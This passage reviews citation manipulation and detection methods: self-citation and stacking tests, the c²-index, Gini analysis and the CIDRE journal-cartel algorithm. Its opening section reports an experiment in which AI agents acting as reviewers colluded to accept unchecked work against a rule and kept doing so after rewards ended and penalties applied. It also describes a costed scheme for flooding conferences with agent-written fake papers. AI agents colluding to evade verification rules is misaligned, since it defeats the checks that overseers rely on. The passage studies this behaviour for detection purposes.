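| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
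| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude. The other agents began colluding because of the reward but continued because they remembered earlier episodes.

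Replacing one agent with a fresh copy helped only if the reward had also stopped. The new agent then never accepted, although its partner kept accepting in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts. If the reward continued, collusion often came back. It appeared within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also came back when the new agent ran on another company's model.

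Some pairs agreed openly to break the rule. One Gemini agent wrote, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". The chat log preserved this agreement, evidence of a kind that investigators of human cartels usually lack. Most pairs made no such agreement; one agent began accepting summaries, and the other did the same.

"Collusion" is a rather strong word for this. No agent could follow the rule and still approve good work, so accepting a summary was a reasonable adaptation. When Cahyono allowed complete logs through and planted faulty work, agents that had colluded still checked whether the code worked, and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

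The experiment also rewarded agents for accurate verdicts, not for having their work accepted. In a citation exchange, the author who adds the reference gets nothing until somebody returns the favour. The experiment shows that two agents can keep breaking a rule together after the reason for breaking it has gone, but it doesn't show that agents would set up an exchange of favours.

### A forecast about conferences

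Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, predict a different kind of group manipulation. Many AI conferences accept a similar share of submissions every year. Someone could therefore flood a conference with weak papers written by agents, which would raise the number of papers it accepts and improve the chances of the genuine ones. If α is the usual acceptance rate, N_h the number of genuine papers and N_a the number of fake ones, and reviewers reject all the fakes, then

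acceptance rate for genuine papers = α × (1 + N_a ÷ N_h).

If 10,000 genuine papers are submitted and the usual acceptance rate is 25 per cent, adding 2,000 fakes would raise the rate for genuine papers to 30 per cent. Shan and colleagues put the cost of a fake at $2.33 to write and less than $1 to submit, so all 2,000 would cost less than $6,660.

This may not be worth the effort. A group with 20 papers in the pool could expect six acceptances instead of five, while other authors would get the other 499 extra places without doing anything. The group could submit the same fakes to several conferences, but organisers could remove obvious junk before calculating how many papers to accept.

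Shan and colleagues submitted one agent-written paper to confirm that the process worked, then withdrew it. They report no real attack, so their study is a forecast of what people might do with agents. It also concerns acceptance rates, not citations.

### Agents and human manipulators compared

People who inflate their citations usually want the rewards that citations bring, and their behaviour follows those incentives fairly closely. In Italy, self-citation rose most among academics who could still be promoted. An agent may have no comparable motive. It can pad references because it was told to include sources, because training favoured long lists, or because the pipeline kept only the drafts with the most references. These causes would produce the same reference list but need different fixes, and changing the prompt would address only the first.

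Both authors and agents can keep a habit after the incentive for it ends. Lokman Meho expected the surgery journals' citation rule to go on affecting authors after the publisher had dropped it. The agents in Cahyono's experiment continued for at least five episodes after they learned that the reward had stopped. An agent with a long memory may therefore not change immediately when an operator removes citation credit from its score, although the operator, unlike a publisher, can erase that memory.

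A sharper difference between citation manipulation by people and gaming by agents is how much money and effort each takes. One citation mill charged up to $6 per citation, and editors who coerced authors needed a supply of people who wanted to publish. Agents can write citing papers for very little money. They can also experiment in ways that most authors would not have the patience to try with a journal. In a single run, one group of agents made about 150 submissions to the same judges.

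An editor may wait more than a year to find out whether a tactic has raised the journal's impact factor, and in the meantime Clarivate can exclude the suspicious citations. An agent scored by a citation predictor gets its result immediately and can adjust the next draft, so it may discover weaknesses that no person has tried to exploit. This advantage disappears if the operator scores agents on citations received, because those take time to arrive.

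A suspicious record can also follow a person to their next job, but an agent's identity is much less fixed. A fresh copy given a colluding agent's name behaved honestly at first, and a colluding agent kept its habits with a new partner, so the habits came from the agent's memory rather than its name. Banning an account would achieve little if the operator, or another agent, could copy its memory into a new one. Separate accounts may not be independent either. Cahyono cites work finding that models from the same family more often make the same choice when they can't communicate. Ten copies of one model might therefore favour the same papers without any agreement, and their citations could look like a cartel's.

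Fear of punishment seems to restrain people somewhat. Fong and Wilhite's explanation of why editors targeted junior authors assumes that editors worried about complaints. Among agents, an unexplained loss of 10 points had no significant effect on collusion in any of the three models, and adding an audit message reduced it sharply in only one. The contrast is easy to exaggerate, however, because people who manipulate citations often face no penalty. According to the University of Eastern Finland, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the papers with fabricated references when the *Lancet* team finished its audit.

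The case for learning from human manipulators depends on the scores having the same weaknesses, not on agents thinking like people. If a score counts references regardless of their purpose, adding unnecessary ones will raise it, whoever writes the paper. In the experiments, agents also cheated more after a cheat had gained acceptance. This resembles a pattern in Fong and Wilhite's survey, where authors who had received a coercive request were more willing to pad their references, though the survey couldn't show whether the request or the willingness came first.

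The main objection to the comparison is that nearly all the agents in these experiments were responding to an immediate check, such as a test, a judge or a verdict. Human citation manipulation often involves building a reputation over years, through partners who may not return a favour until much later. Nobody has shown agents doing that. The human record also can't show how often agents will cheat, because when two models were given the same accepted cheat, one copied it almost every time and the other never did.

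These objections do less to weaken predictions about padding or self-citation than predictions about agents trading favours. An agent that controls its own reference list can inflate a score without a partner or a long wait, and a pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring drafts could produce the same result even if the agent learns nothing.

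## Testing whether citations come from too few sources

When authors pad their own reference lists, editors coerce authors into adding citations, or mills sell citations in bulk, a few sources supply too many of the citations. An auditor can look for this by counting, without mapping a whole citation network. It makes sense to start with tests that need only a few totals for each journal or author, and to collect full lists of citing papers later.

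The citation counts may be wrong. Retraction Watch's *Bug in Springer Nature metadata may be causing ‘significant, systemic’ citation inflation* describes errors in a publisher's records that may have inflated some counts. An auditor who doesn't check a sample of citations against the papers could mistake a database error for manipulation.

### The self-citation share

The first test needs two totals:

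self-citation share = citations from the journal's or author's own papers ÷ all citations received.

A high share can mean that a journal cites itself a lot or that few others cite it. To tell these apart, an auditor can divide the same self-citations by all the references that the journal's papers make. Here are two invented journals:

| | Journal A | Journal B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 200 | 25 |
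| References in those papers | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Citations received | 200 | 200 |
| Self-citations | 80 | 80 |
| Share of citations received | 40% | 40% |
| Share of references given | 1% | 8% |

Journal B's papers cite the journal about three times each, whereas fewer than half of Journal A's papers can contain more than one reference to Journal A. Journal A's problem is mostly that papers in other journals rarely cite it.

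For authors, the result also depends on whose self-citations count. *Trends in self-citation rates in high-impact neurology, neuroscience, and psychiatry journals* (Rosenblatt, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a paper with 100 references, of which 5 are by the first author, 10 are by the last author and 18 are by at least one of the paper's authors. Its self-citation rate is 5, 10 or 18 per cent, depending on the definition. In the journals studied, the averages for 2016 to 2020 were 4.0 per cent for first authors, 8.2 per cent for last authors and 14.4 per cent for any author. An auditor who compared one person's rate with the "any author" average would miss many excessive self-citations.

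The test also misses every citation from a friend, a customer of the same mill or a sister journal.

### The distortion of rank

A journal may cite itself heavily and gain little from it. Clarivate therefore ranks all the journals in a subject category twice, with and without self-citations, and calls the percentage shift in a journal's rank its distortion. The simplest reading of this is:

rank distortion = (rank without self-citations − rank with them) ÷ number of journals in the category.

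The auditor needs the impact factor of every journal in the category, both with and without self-citations. Suppose a journal scores 3.0 with self-citations and 1.5 without them, in a category of 50 journals where no other journal cites itself. If ten other journals score between 1.5 and 3.0, removing self-citations drops the journal ten places, and the distortion is 10 ÷ 50 = 20 per cent. If only three do, the distortion is 6 per cent.

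The journal behaved identically in both cases, so rank distortion measures how much it gained rather than the extent of its manipulation. A journal far ahead of its rivals could cite itself heavily and still have a rank distortion of zero.

### Where the limits seemed to be

The publisher of the impact factor did not say how much self-citation would get a journal suppressed. In a 2017 post for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about scholarly publishing, Phil Davis tried to work this out from the journals suppressed based on data from 2013 to 2015.

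In every journal suppressed for self-citation, at least 50 per cent of the citations that counted towards the impact factor came from the journal itself. The rank distortion was at least 20 per cent in all of them except *Foundations of Science*, which had a self-citation share of 69 per cent but a distortion of 13 per cent. *Land Degradation & Development* had a self-citation share of 33 per cent in 2015 and kept its impact factor.

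These figures are the lowest values among suppressed journals, so any actual limit could be lower. If there was a fixed limit on the self-citation share alone, comparing the two groups puts it above 33 per cent and no higher than 50. *Land Degradation & Development* might also have escaped suppression because its rank moved too little.

### When one journal supplies another

Citation stacking needs a test for pairs of journals, because the donor's citations don't count as the recipient's self-citations. The auditor needs to know how many citations each donor gives the recipient and the publication years of the cited papers. Two shares then matter:

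donor's contribution = donor's citations within the two-year window ÷ all citations in the recipient's impact factor

concentration = donor's citations within the two-year window ÷ all the donor's citations to the recipient.

Davis found that for every recipient suppressed for stacking, a donor's contribution was at least 15 per cent and its concentration was at least 80 per cent. Suppose 400 citations count towards a recipient's impact factor. A donor cites the recipient 100 times, and 85 of those citations fall within the two-year window. The donor's contribution is 85 ÷ 400 = 21 per cent and its concentration is 85 ÷ 100 = 85 per cent, so both are above the minimums Davis found.

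The donor could avoid this result by citing the recipient's older papers ten more times. The concentration would fall to 85 ÷ 110 = 77 per cent, and the recipient would keep all 85 useful citations. Three donors could also split the 85 citations, supplying about 28 each, or 7 per cent of the total per donor.

Testing each source against its own limit can miss the sources' combined effect. *Land Degradation & Development* received 33 per cent of its impact-factor citations from itself and 26 per cent from the journal *Solid Earth*, with a concentration of 68 per cent. Neither share was high enough to lead to suppression, but together they made up 59 per cent of the citations and raised the impact factor to about 2.4 times what it would have been without them. An auditor should therefore add up the suspicious sources as well as test them one at a time.

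Scopus instead flagged a journal if its self-citation rate was at least twice that of its peers. If the peers averaged 10 per cent, Scopus would flag a journal at 20 per cent, far below the level at which Davis found that journals were suppressed.

### What Clarivate has changed

Davis's figures no longer reflect how Clarivate makes its decisions. Before 2020, the company looked for extreme outliers and compared each journal with all the others in its edition of the Journal Citation Reports, which covers many subjects. Since then, it has compared journals within their subject categories and examined the references a journal gives as well as the citations it receives. Examining the references helps to distinguish cases like Journals A and B.

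Clarivate's *Web of Science Journal Citation Reports* suppression policy of 2020 also exempted journals in the lowest quarter by total citations or impact factor, on the grounds that they gained little. In its example of stacking, a donor journal supplied nearly 17 per cent of all the recipient's citations and nearly 25 per cent of those counted in its impact factor. Almost all the donor's citations fell within the two-year window. This pair would also have exceeded both of Davis's figures.

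In its June 2026 guide, Clarivate lists what it examines but gives no numerical limits. For self-citation, it looks at the effect on the journal's impact factor and rank, and at the share of self-citations among the citations the journal receives and the references it gives. For stacking, it looks at how much of the recipient's total citations and impact factor comes from the donor, and at how concentrated the donor's citations are in the two-year window. It also searches for individual papers that cite the recipient almost exclusively, like the reviews that the editors of *Cell Transplantation* co-wrote.

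The guide no longer mentions the exemption for the lowest quarter. New journals remain exempt from suppression for stacking because all their papers are recent, so citations to them are bound to be concentrated. In the 2025 release, 20 journals lost their impact factors for excessive self-citation or stacking, according to Retraction Watch's *Citation issues cost these 20 journals their impact factors this year* (2025).

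### How many people supply half an author's citations

An individual author has no category rank, but an auditor can count the people who account for most of the author's citations. *Metrics to Detect Small-Scale and Large-Scale Citation Orchestration* (Evdaimon, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) counts the citing authors needed to account for half of the total. The calculation requires the author list of every citing paper. It starts with the person whose papers supply the most citations, removes those papers, and repeats the search among the rest. Removing the papers prevents the same citation from being counted again for a co-author.

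Suppose an author has 1,000 citations. The most frequent citer's papers supply 250 of them. Among the remaining papers, a second person's supply 150 and a third person's supply 100. These three people account for 500 citations, half the total, so the author scores 3.

Evdaimon and colleagues calculated this for about 1.5 million authors with more than five papers and at least 1,000 citations each. Outside physics and astronomy, the median was 36 people, and the lowest 1 per cent of authors scored below 5. The test fails in particle physics, where huge collaborations list everyone on every paper and cite their own earlier work, so one member's name can account for most of another's citations. When the team included physics and astronomy, 73 per cent of the authors in the lowest group came from those fields.

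A second measure needs only an author's total citations, C, and h-index, h:

ratio = C ÷ h².

An h-index of h requires at least h² citations, so the ratio of citations to h² can't fall below 1. A low ratio means that most of the citations counted towards the h-index. The median was 4.11, and 1 per cent of authors scored below about 2.45. The scientist who received 45 citations from each of 45 papers would score 2,025 ÷ 45² = 1.0 if those citations all went to the same 45 works. Ibrahim and colleagues' invented scientist scored 380 ÷ 19² = 1.05.

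Manipulators can raise the ratio by adding citations to papers that already have plenty. In the first case, reaching 2.45 would take another 2,936 citations, more than the original scheme produced. That would be expensive at a citation mill's prices, but not for someone who can generate citing papers almost for free. Some honest authors also score low because their papers happen to be cited about equally often. Chemists made up 6 per cent of all authors but 14 per cent of the lowest-scoring group.

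### The citation concentration index

The next tests require the number of times each citing paper refers to the author's work. The simplest test divides the author's citations by the number of citing papers. *Features and signals in precocious citation impact* (Ioannidis, Vall-llosera Camps and Haunschild, 2025) reports a median ratio of 1.33 among 217,097 highly cited authors. Because the ratio is an average, it can hide a few papers that cite the author unusually often.

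The citation concentration index, or c²-index, that Ibrahim and colleagues proposed is harder to evade in this way. An author's index is the largest number n for which n papers each cite the author at least n times. The c²-percentage is the share of the author's citations that come from papers that cite them at least n times. Multiplying the two gives an adjusted index.

Two hypothetical authors each have 100 citations, none of them self-citations. Sixty papers cite one of Author A's works, 14 cite two and 4 cite three. Twenty papers cite one of Author B's works and 8 cite ten.

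| | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 100 | 100 |
| Citing papers | 78 | 28 |
| Citations per citing paper | 1.28 | 3.57 |
| c²-index | 3 | 8 |
| c²-percentage | 12% | 80% |
| Adjusted index | 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 | 8 × 0.80 = 6.4 |

Author A has an index of 3 because at least three papers cite them three times, but no paper cites them four times. Eight papers cite Author B at least eight times each and supply 80 of the 100 citations.

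Ibrahim and colleagues calculated the index for scientists with at least 100 citations in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 200 million papers that Microsoft retired at the end of 2021. Only about 1 per cent had an index above 12. Author B's index of 8 would therefore not stand out, but an adjusted index of 6.4 would be very rare, since only 485 scientists in the whole database reached 5. Some Nobel laureates had an index above 40 because later papers often cite many of their works together, but those papers supplied only a small part of their citations, so none had an adjusted index above 2.

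Four scientists known from public scandals, such as extreme self-citation or abuse of an editor's role, all scored above 5. This is encouraging, but the team chose them because they were already notorious. Their scores don't show how many of the other scientists above 5 did anything wrong. Some may not have, since a single paper might cite dozens of works by a pioneer in a small field.

The adjusted index is also bad at detecting modest purchases by established authors. Suppose 500 papers each cite an author once. The index is 1, the percentage is 100 and the adjusted index is 1. The author then buys 50 citations, ten in each of five papers. The index rises to 5, but the percentage falls to 9 per cent (50 of 550 citations), so the adjusted index drops to 0.45 and the author looks better than before the purchase. An auditor should also look at the index and the percentage separately, and compare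 them from year to year.

### Authors cited unusually often within single papers

In *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers* (2022), published before the c²-index appeared, Wren and Georgescu looked for a similar pattern among 20,803 active biomedical authors. Each author had at least 100 papers in the citation data and a name distinctive enough to follow. Wren and Georgescu excluded self-citations because they were looking for authors who had influenced other people's reference lists, perhaps as reviewers or editors.

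Most papers that cite an author cite one work, fewer cite two, and fewer still cite three. Wren and Georgescu found that these numbers usually follow Zipf's law, in which the number of papers with n citations to the author is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ nᵏ for some constant k. With k = 3, an author cited once by 1,000 papers could expect two citations from 125 papers, three from about 37, and ten from one. Thirty papers with ten citations each would clearly depart from this pattern.

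To summarise the whole distribution in one number, they used the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. If n papers cite an author, xᵢ is the number of citations from paper i, and x̄ is the average per paper, then

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) ÷ (2n²x̄).

The index is 0 if every citing paper contributes equally and approaches 1 if one paper supplies nearly all the citations. Author B has 8 × 20 = 160 pairs of citing papers in which one gives ten citations and the other gives one. Each pair differs by 9 and enters the sum twice, so the sum is 2,880. The denominator is 2 × 28² × (100 ÷ 28) = 5,600, which gives G = 0.51. Author A's index is 0.18.

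The Gini index can miss the crudest manipulation. If an author's 100 citations all came from ten papers that each cited the author ten times, the citations would be evenly spread and G would be 0, but the c²-index would be 10, the highest possible with 100 citations. The Gini index works best when an author has ordinary citations as well as suspicious ones, so it is worth running both tests.

Wren and Georgescu next asked how many authors had a higher Gini index than chance would explain. They fitted a normal curve to the lower half of the results, assuming that manipulation would raise an author's index but hardly ever lower it. The null hypothesis was that an author's index came from this curve. At a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, they could reject it for 81 authors (0.4 per cent), about four of whom would be false alarms. At 10 per cent, they could reject it for 231 authors (1.1 per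 cent).

The whole upper half of the real distribution also contained more authors than the curve predicted. The excess was 3,284 authors, or 16 per cent, and Wren and Georgescu suggest that about this many may have manipulated references at least once. This estimate applies to the group and doesn't identify individuals, so it can't justify suspecting any particular author outside the extreme cases.

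The 16 per cent figure also depends heavily on the assumption that honest authors would form a symmetrical curve. Narrow specialities, survey articles and spelling variants of an author's name could all stretch the upper side of the curve without any manipulation, so the figure is better treated as a rough upper estimate. The smaller figures are more reliable, though they also measure unusual patterns, not proven misconduct. Wren and Georgescu note that their estimate of 0.4 to 1.1 per cent agrees with an Elsevier study that found clear misconduct in 0.79 per cent of 69,000 peer reviews. But one study counted authors and the other counted reviews, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

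Other warning signs make the extreme cases more convincing. Wren and Georgescu looked for long runs of consecutive references to one author, multiple papers that each cited the same author many times, and citations concentrated in one journal. They also counted papers with 17 or more references to the same outside author, which occurred only once in 3,942 papers that cited the author at all.

The author with the highest Gini index had received 17 or more citations from each of 73 papers, 72 of them in *Surgical Endoscopy*. A sample of these papers consisted mostly of commentaries on the journal's other papers. The second-ranked author had received that many citations from each of 60 papers, which were spread across more journals and often used the same phrases before a long block of references. Wren and Georgescu contacted one journal where this author was an editor, and its investigation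 found that he had coerced authors into citing him, which citation counts alone could not have shown.

Long reviews can produce similar numbers without any manipulation. When Wren and Georgescu excluded papers with more than 150 references, one author in the top 1 per cent fell 788 places, while the others fell by an average of one. An auditor should repeat the test without the papers that have the longest reference lists, and read the papers behind any result that changes sharply.

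### Adjusting for field, size and age

All these measures vary for reasons unrelated to gaming. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that clinical trials in neuroscience had a first-author self-citation rate of 6.1 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for research on biological mechanisms. Researchers in a small speciality have fewer other people to cite. A single limit for all subjects would flag too many researchers in small specialities and miss manipulators in fields where self-citation is rare.

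A prolific author has more papers that someone could cite together, so Wren and Georgescu used each author's total citations to estimate how many warning signs to expect, then divided the observed number by that estimate. If authors with 5,000 citations typically have two papers that cite them 17 or more times, an author with six has three times the expected number. If authors with 50,000 citations typically have twelve, six is half the expected number.

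The two kinds of self-citation share change in opposite directions over a career. Self-citations often make up a high share of the citations that junior academics receive, partly because other people's citations take years to appear in print, as *Why self-citations are not usually problematic* explains. But the share of authors' references that are to their own work rises over time, since they have more to cite. In the neuroscience journals, this share was about 5 per cent for first authors who had been publishing for 10 years and more than 10 per cent after 30 years. An auditor who used the wrong comparison could therefore flag researchers merely because they are little known or have had long careers.

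Matching each author with a similar one reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026), in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, paired 9,431 authors who published mainly in low-influence journals with authors from high-influence journals. The pairs shared a broad subject area and had a similar h-index for recent work. Among other things, the study measured how narrowly each author's references were distributed:

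concentration of references = sum of the squared shares going to each cited author.

Someone who cites four people equally scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and someone who cites ten equally scores 0.10. The low-influence group averaged 0.087 and the other group averaged 0.028. Part of this gap may come from differences in how many references the authors had, because an author with only five recorded references to five different people can't score below 0.20. Two authors with the same h-index can have very different numbers of references. The subject areas were also broad, with only five covering all of science and scholarship.

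Comparing authors only within a narrow subfield can hide excessive self-citation that is common there. Ioannidis and colleagues flagged authors whose self-citation share exceeded that of 95 per cent of highly cited authors in the same field. They used broad fields instead of the 174 subfields available, because widespread self-citation in a subfield would raise the norm there. If the 95th percentile were 25 per cent in a broad field but 45 per cent in a subfield where many people gamed their citation counts, an author at 40 per cent would exceed the broad field's threshold but not the subfield's. Honest specialists could also exceed the broad threshold, so an auditor should run both comparisons and investigate the subfield when the results differ.

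## Finding groups that cite each other too much

As the example of the ten researchers showed, a cartel can spread its citations so widely that a test of single authors or pairs would find little. An auditor who suspects one has to search the network of who cites whom for groups whose members cite one another too much. This is hard because the auditor must estimate how much honest colleagues would cite one another.

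### Why a dense group is normal

Network scientists call a set of points a community if the points have more links among themselves than to the rest of the network, and they have standard algorithms for finding communities. In a citation network, these algorithms mostly find research fields, because authors in the same field read and cite the same work.

In *Toward the Discovery of Citation Cartels in Citation Networks*, Fister, Fister and Perc (2016) defined a cartel as a group of authors who cite each other disproportionately more than they cite other groups working on the same subject. The procedure they outlined, which they tried only on an artificial network, is cruder than this definition. It flags any two authors who have exchanged more than 10 citations, a limit that two specialists who have worked on the same problem for 20 years could easily pass honestly.

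Journals can also have ordinary reasons to cite each other heavily. In *On Good and Bad Intentions behind Anomalous Citation Patterns among Journals*, Chakraborty, Pradhan and colleagues (2018) studied computer science journals and often found a review journal or sister journal exchanging citations with an older journal in the same field. They looked for sudden jumps in impact factor and did not treat a large exchange over many years as anomalous in itself.

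### How CIDRE estimates the excess

*Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2021) estimates how many citations journals would exchange as ordinary members of their fields, then searches for groups of journals that exchange more than that. The algorithm is called CIDRE, for "citation donors and recipients".

CIDRE builds a separate network of journals for each year. The link from journal i to journal j is weighted by the number of citations from papers that i published that year to papers that j published in the previous two years. Only citations to papers from those two years count towards j's impact factor.

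CIDRE then needs a null model, a statistical account of the citations to expect if nobody were manipulating. It uses a degree-corrected stochastic block model, which sorts journals into blocks according to whom they cite and who cites them. The blocks roughly correspond to research fields. "Degree-corrected" means that the model also allows for the number of citations each journal gives and receives. For any two journals,

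expected citations from i to j = citations from i's block to j's block × i's share of the citations its block gives × j's share of the citations its block receives.

If the result is below 1, CIDRE raises it to 1, so that a single citation between two tiny journals can't look excessive.

The citations from i to j count as excessive only if they pass two tests. More than half of i's citations to j that year must be to papers from the previous two years, and their number must be too high to be plausibly due to chance. For the second test, CIDRE models citations with a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. It corrects for testing many pairs at once, so that about 1 per cent of the links it flags should be false alarms if the null model is right.

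CIDRE deletes every link that fails either test and gives each journal two scores. If U is the set of journals still under consideration, then

donor score = excessive citations the journal gives to others in U ÷ all citations it gives

recipient score = excessive citations the journal receives from others in U ÷ all citations it receives.

The denominators cover only citations to papers from the previous two years, but they include self-citations and citations exchanged with journals outside U.

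At the start, U contains every journal. CIDRE removes a journal if both its scores are below 0.15, recalculates the scores of the journals linked to it, and repeats this until every remaining journal has at least one score of 0.15 or more. It then groups the journals that are still connected by excessive links and discards any group whose members exchanged fewer than 50 citations, not counting self-citations. Kojaku and colleagues chose 0.15 to match the 15 per cent minimum among recipients suppressed for stacking.

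### Four journals by hand

Suppose journals A, B, C and D belong to the same block. Its journals give 20,000 citations and receive 20,000, and 16,000 of the citations they give go to journals in the block.

| Journal | Citations given | Citations received |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 250 |
| B | 300 | 250 |
| C | 400 | 250 |
| D | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The expected number of citations from A to B is 16,000 × (200 ÷ 20,000) × (250 ÷ 20,000) = 2. The same calculation gives the other expected values:

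| Link | Actual citations | Expected citations | Excessive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 80 | 2 | yes |
| C to B | 30 | 4 | yes |
| D to C | 60 | 10 | yes |
| A to D | 20 | 16 | no |
| B to A | 4 | 3 | no |

This assumes that the three excessive links also pass the test for recent papers. The 20 citations from A to D are unremarkable because D is a large journal in A's own field, and chance alone would produce 20 or more about 19 per cent of the time.

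A null model without blocks ignores fields, so it would wrongly make the 20 citations from A to D look highly suspicious. If the whole database held a million citations, the model would predict only 200 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.4 citations from A to D.

CIDRE next calculates the scores and starts removing journals. Scores missing from this table are zero throughout.

| Score | All four journals | After removing D | After removing C |
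|---|---|---|---|
| A, donor | 80 ÷ 200 = 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B, recipient | 110 ÷ 250 = 0.44 | 0.44 | 80 ÷ 250 = 0.32 |
| C, recipient | 60 ÷ 250 = 0.24 | 0 | – |
| C, donor | 30 ÷ 400 = 0.075 | 0.075 | – |
| D, donor | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 0.06 | – | – |

CIDRE removes D first because both of its scores are below 0.15. C's recipient score depended entirely on D, so CIDRE removes C next. A and B remain, with 80 citations between them, and CIDRE reports them as a group.

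A group can hide from CIDRE by adding self-citations, which increase the denominators of its scores. If B added 300 self-citations, it would receive 550 citations in total, and its final recipient score would fall to 80 ÷ 550 = 0.145. CIDRE would then remove B, A would lose its only recipient, and the group would disappear. But at least 300 of B's 550 citations would be self-citations, which the simpler self-citation test would easily detect, so it is worth running both tests.

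### What CIDRE found

Kojaku and colleagues applied CIDRE to 48,821 journals in Microsoft Academic Graph. They found 184 groups for the years 2010 to 2019, with an average of four journals each.

They checked these results against the 46 pairs of journals that the Journal Citation Reports had suppressed for stacking. Merging pairs that shared a journal in the same year left 22 groups. They counted one of these groups as found if CIDRE reported a group in which at least two journals, and at least half of all members, came from it. CIDRE found 12 of the 22 at least once, 11 of them by the year of suppression and 10 earlier than the Journal Citation Reports did.

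The team also tried three community-detection methods, including the block model that CIDRE uses as its null model to estimate normal citation within fields. These methods found at least three times as many groups as CIDRE, but none of those groups matched a suppressed group. Because suppressed groups are small, the team adjusted two of the methods to look for groups of about three to five journals, and still found no match.

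Of the 184 groups CIDRE found, 159 had not led to a suppression. In 93 of those 159, a single paper or author supplied more than a fifth of the citations within the group, so a "group" of journals may be the work of one person. Some groups had innocent explanations.

One of the 159 was the *International Journal of Surgery*, whose rule on citing guidelines Retraction Watch later investigated. CIDRE flagged it together with one sister journal in the 2018 data and with two in the 2019 data. In 2019 the two sister journals cited it 592 times, and 483 of those citations were to a single guideline by one of its editors. Without those 483, its impact factor would have been 20 per cent lower. Kojaku and colleagues published these findings in 2021, almost five years before Clarivate put the journal on hold for reasons that remain unclear.

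### Misses caused by missing data

CIDRE missed some suppressed groups because its database, Microsoft Academic Graph, did not contain their citations. For three of these groups, the database showed no citations from the donors to the other members in the three years before suppression. The software that extracted references for the database sometimes failed, especially on retracted papers. The database had no record of the two retracted reviews that had cited *Cell Transplantation* hundreds of times. When the team added them back, CIDRE found the group.

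Newer databases have gaps as well. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, compared Clarivate's published figures with OpenCitations, a free collection of almost two billion citations. Some publishers had not deposited their journals' reference lists with Crossref, the main registry for scholarly papers, so the open data showed a self-citation share of zero for seven journals that Clarivate had suppressed for self-citation. Several stacking donors were missing for the same reason. Before clearing a journal, an auditor should check that the database includes the reference lists of the journals most likely to cite it.

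A database can also contain citations that don't come from papers. OpenCitations includes records of downloads from a biodiversity database, and these records list the taxonomic papers behind the data. If Mohasel Arjomandi had counted the download records as citing papers, they would have supplied 99.8 per cent of the 2020 citations used to calculate the impact factor of the journal *Zootaxa*.

### Why CIDRE misses large donors

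Better data would not have fixed every problem. Mohasel Arjomandi ran CIDRE on the open data to look for 15 pairs of journals that Clarivate had named for citation stacking between 2018 and 2023, and CIDRE found none of them.

Some of the 15 had missing references or too few citations, but two pairs from 2023 had good coverage. In one, the large journal *Optik* cited the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics*. CIDRE identified these citations as excessive, and the recipient's score was 0.83. But *Optik*'s donor score was only 0.057, because it also gave many citations to other journals. CIDRE removed *Optik*, which reduced the recipient's score to zero, as removing D did to C in the worked example. The same happened to the other pair, whose scores were 0.32 and 0.035.

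Lowering the donor threshold from 0.15 to 0.01 didn't solve the problem. CIDRE still did not isolate any of the 15 pairs, and the largest group grew from 28 journals to 3,056 because large journals have excessive links to many others and so join unrelated cases.

Mohasel Arjomandi got better results by dropping the groups. The revised rule flags a journal if it receives at least 50 excessive citations from other journals and these make up at least 15 per cent of the citations it receives. In the worked example, this rule would flag both B and C.

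Excluding the two journals that inspired it, the rule flagged 10 of 28 journals that Clarivate had listed for stacking (36 per cent), compared with 3.4 per cent of all journals with enough citations to test. Journal size explains part of this difference, since a small journal can hardly receive 50 excessive citations. The rule flagged 7 per cent of unlisted journals similar in size to the listed ones. It flagged *Granular Computing* every year from 2016 to 2020, before Clarivate listed the journal in 2023.

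A much simpler rule, with no null model, did nearly as well. It flags a journal if any one outside donor supplies at least 15 per cent of its citations and at least 50 in total. It found 7 of the 28 rather than 10, a difference that could easily be chance. An auditor who can't fit a block model could reasonably start with this rule. The two rules mostly flagged different journals, so running both would catch more cases.

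Blocks still help limit false alarms. When Mohasel Arjomandi put all the journals in a single block, the revised rule found 14 of the 28 but flagged 11.6 per cent of all journals instead of 3.4 per cent. However, six attempts to fit the same network produced between 2,131 and 2,912 blocks, and the revised rule's flags changed noticeably between attempts. Keeping only the journals flagged in each of seven attempts reduced the share of journals flagged to 2.3 per cent and lost only one of the 10 listed journals.

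These results don't contradict the 12 matches that Kojaku and colleagues reported, because the two studies used different data and mostly different cases. CIDRE can find small journals that give a large share of their citations to one another. In the open data, for example, it found *Liver Cancer* and *Digestive Diseases* as a pair in 2017, a year for which Clarivate suppressed both. CIDRE is poorly suited to finding a large journal that gives many citations to a small one.

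### Papers with identical reference lists

Some schemes are crude enough to find without a null model. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) began after one of the researchers found their own name falsely listed among an article's authors. The article led the team to an account on ResearchGate, a social network where researchers can upload papers without peer review, and then to four similar accounts. The team suspected that all five belonged to businesses that sell citations.

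The accounts had uploaded 2,988 papers. Roughly 1,000 seemed intended to boost citations, and the rest to make the accounts look credible. Some of the older papers were apparently genuine work that the accounts had uploaded again, probably to claim co-authorship.

Erdoğan and colleagues looked for papers with exactly the same references. Even honest papers on the same narrow question normally differ in some of their references, so a shared list suggests a common source. The team found 240 groups of two or more papers with identical lists.

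They then calculated how much the cited authors had gained:

share from groups = citations from papers in these groups ÷ all the author's citations on ResearchGate.

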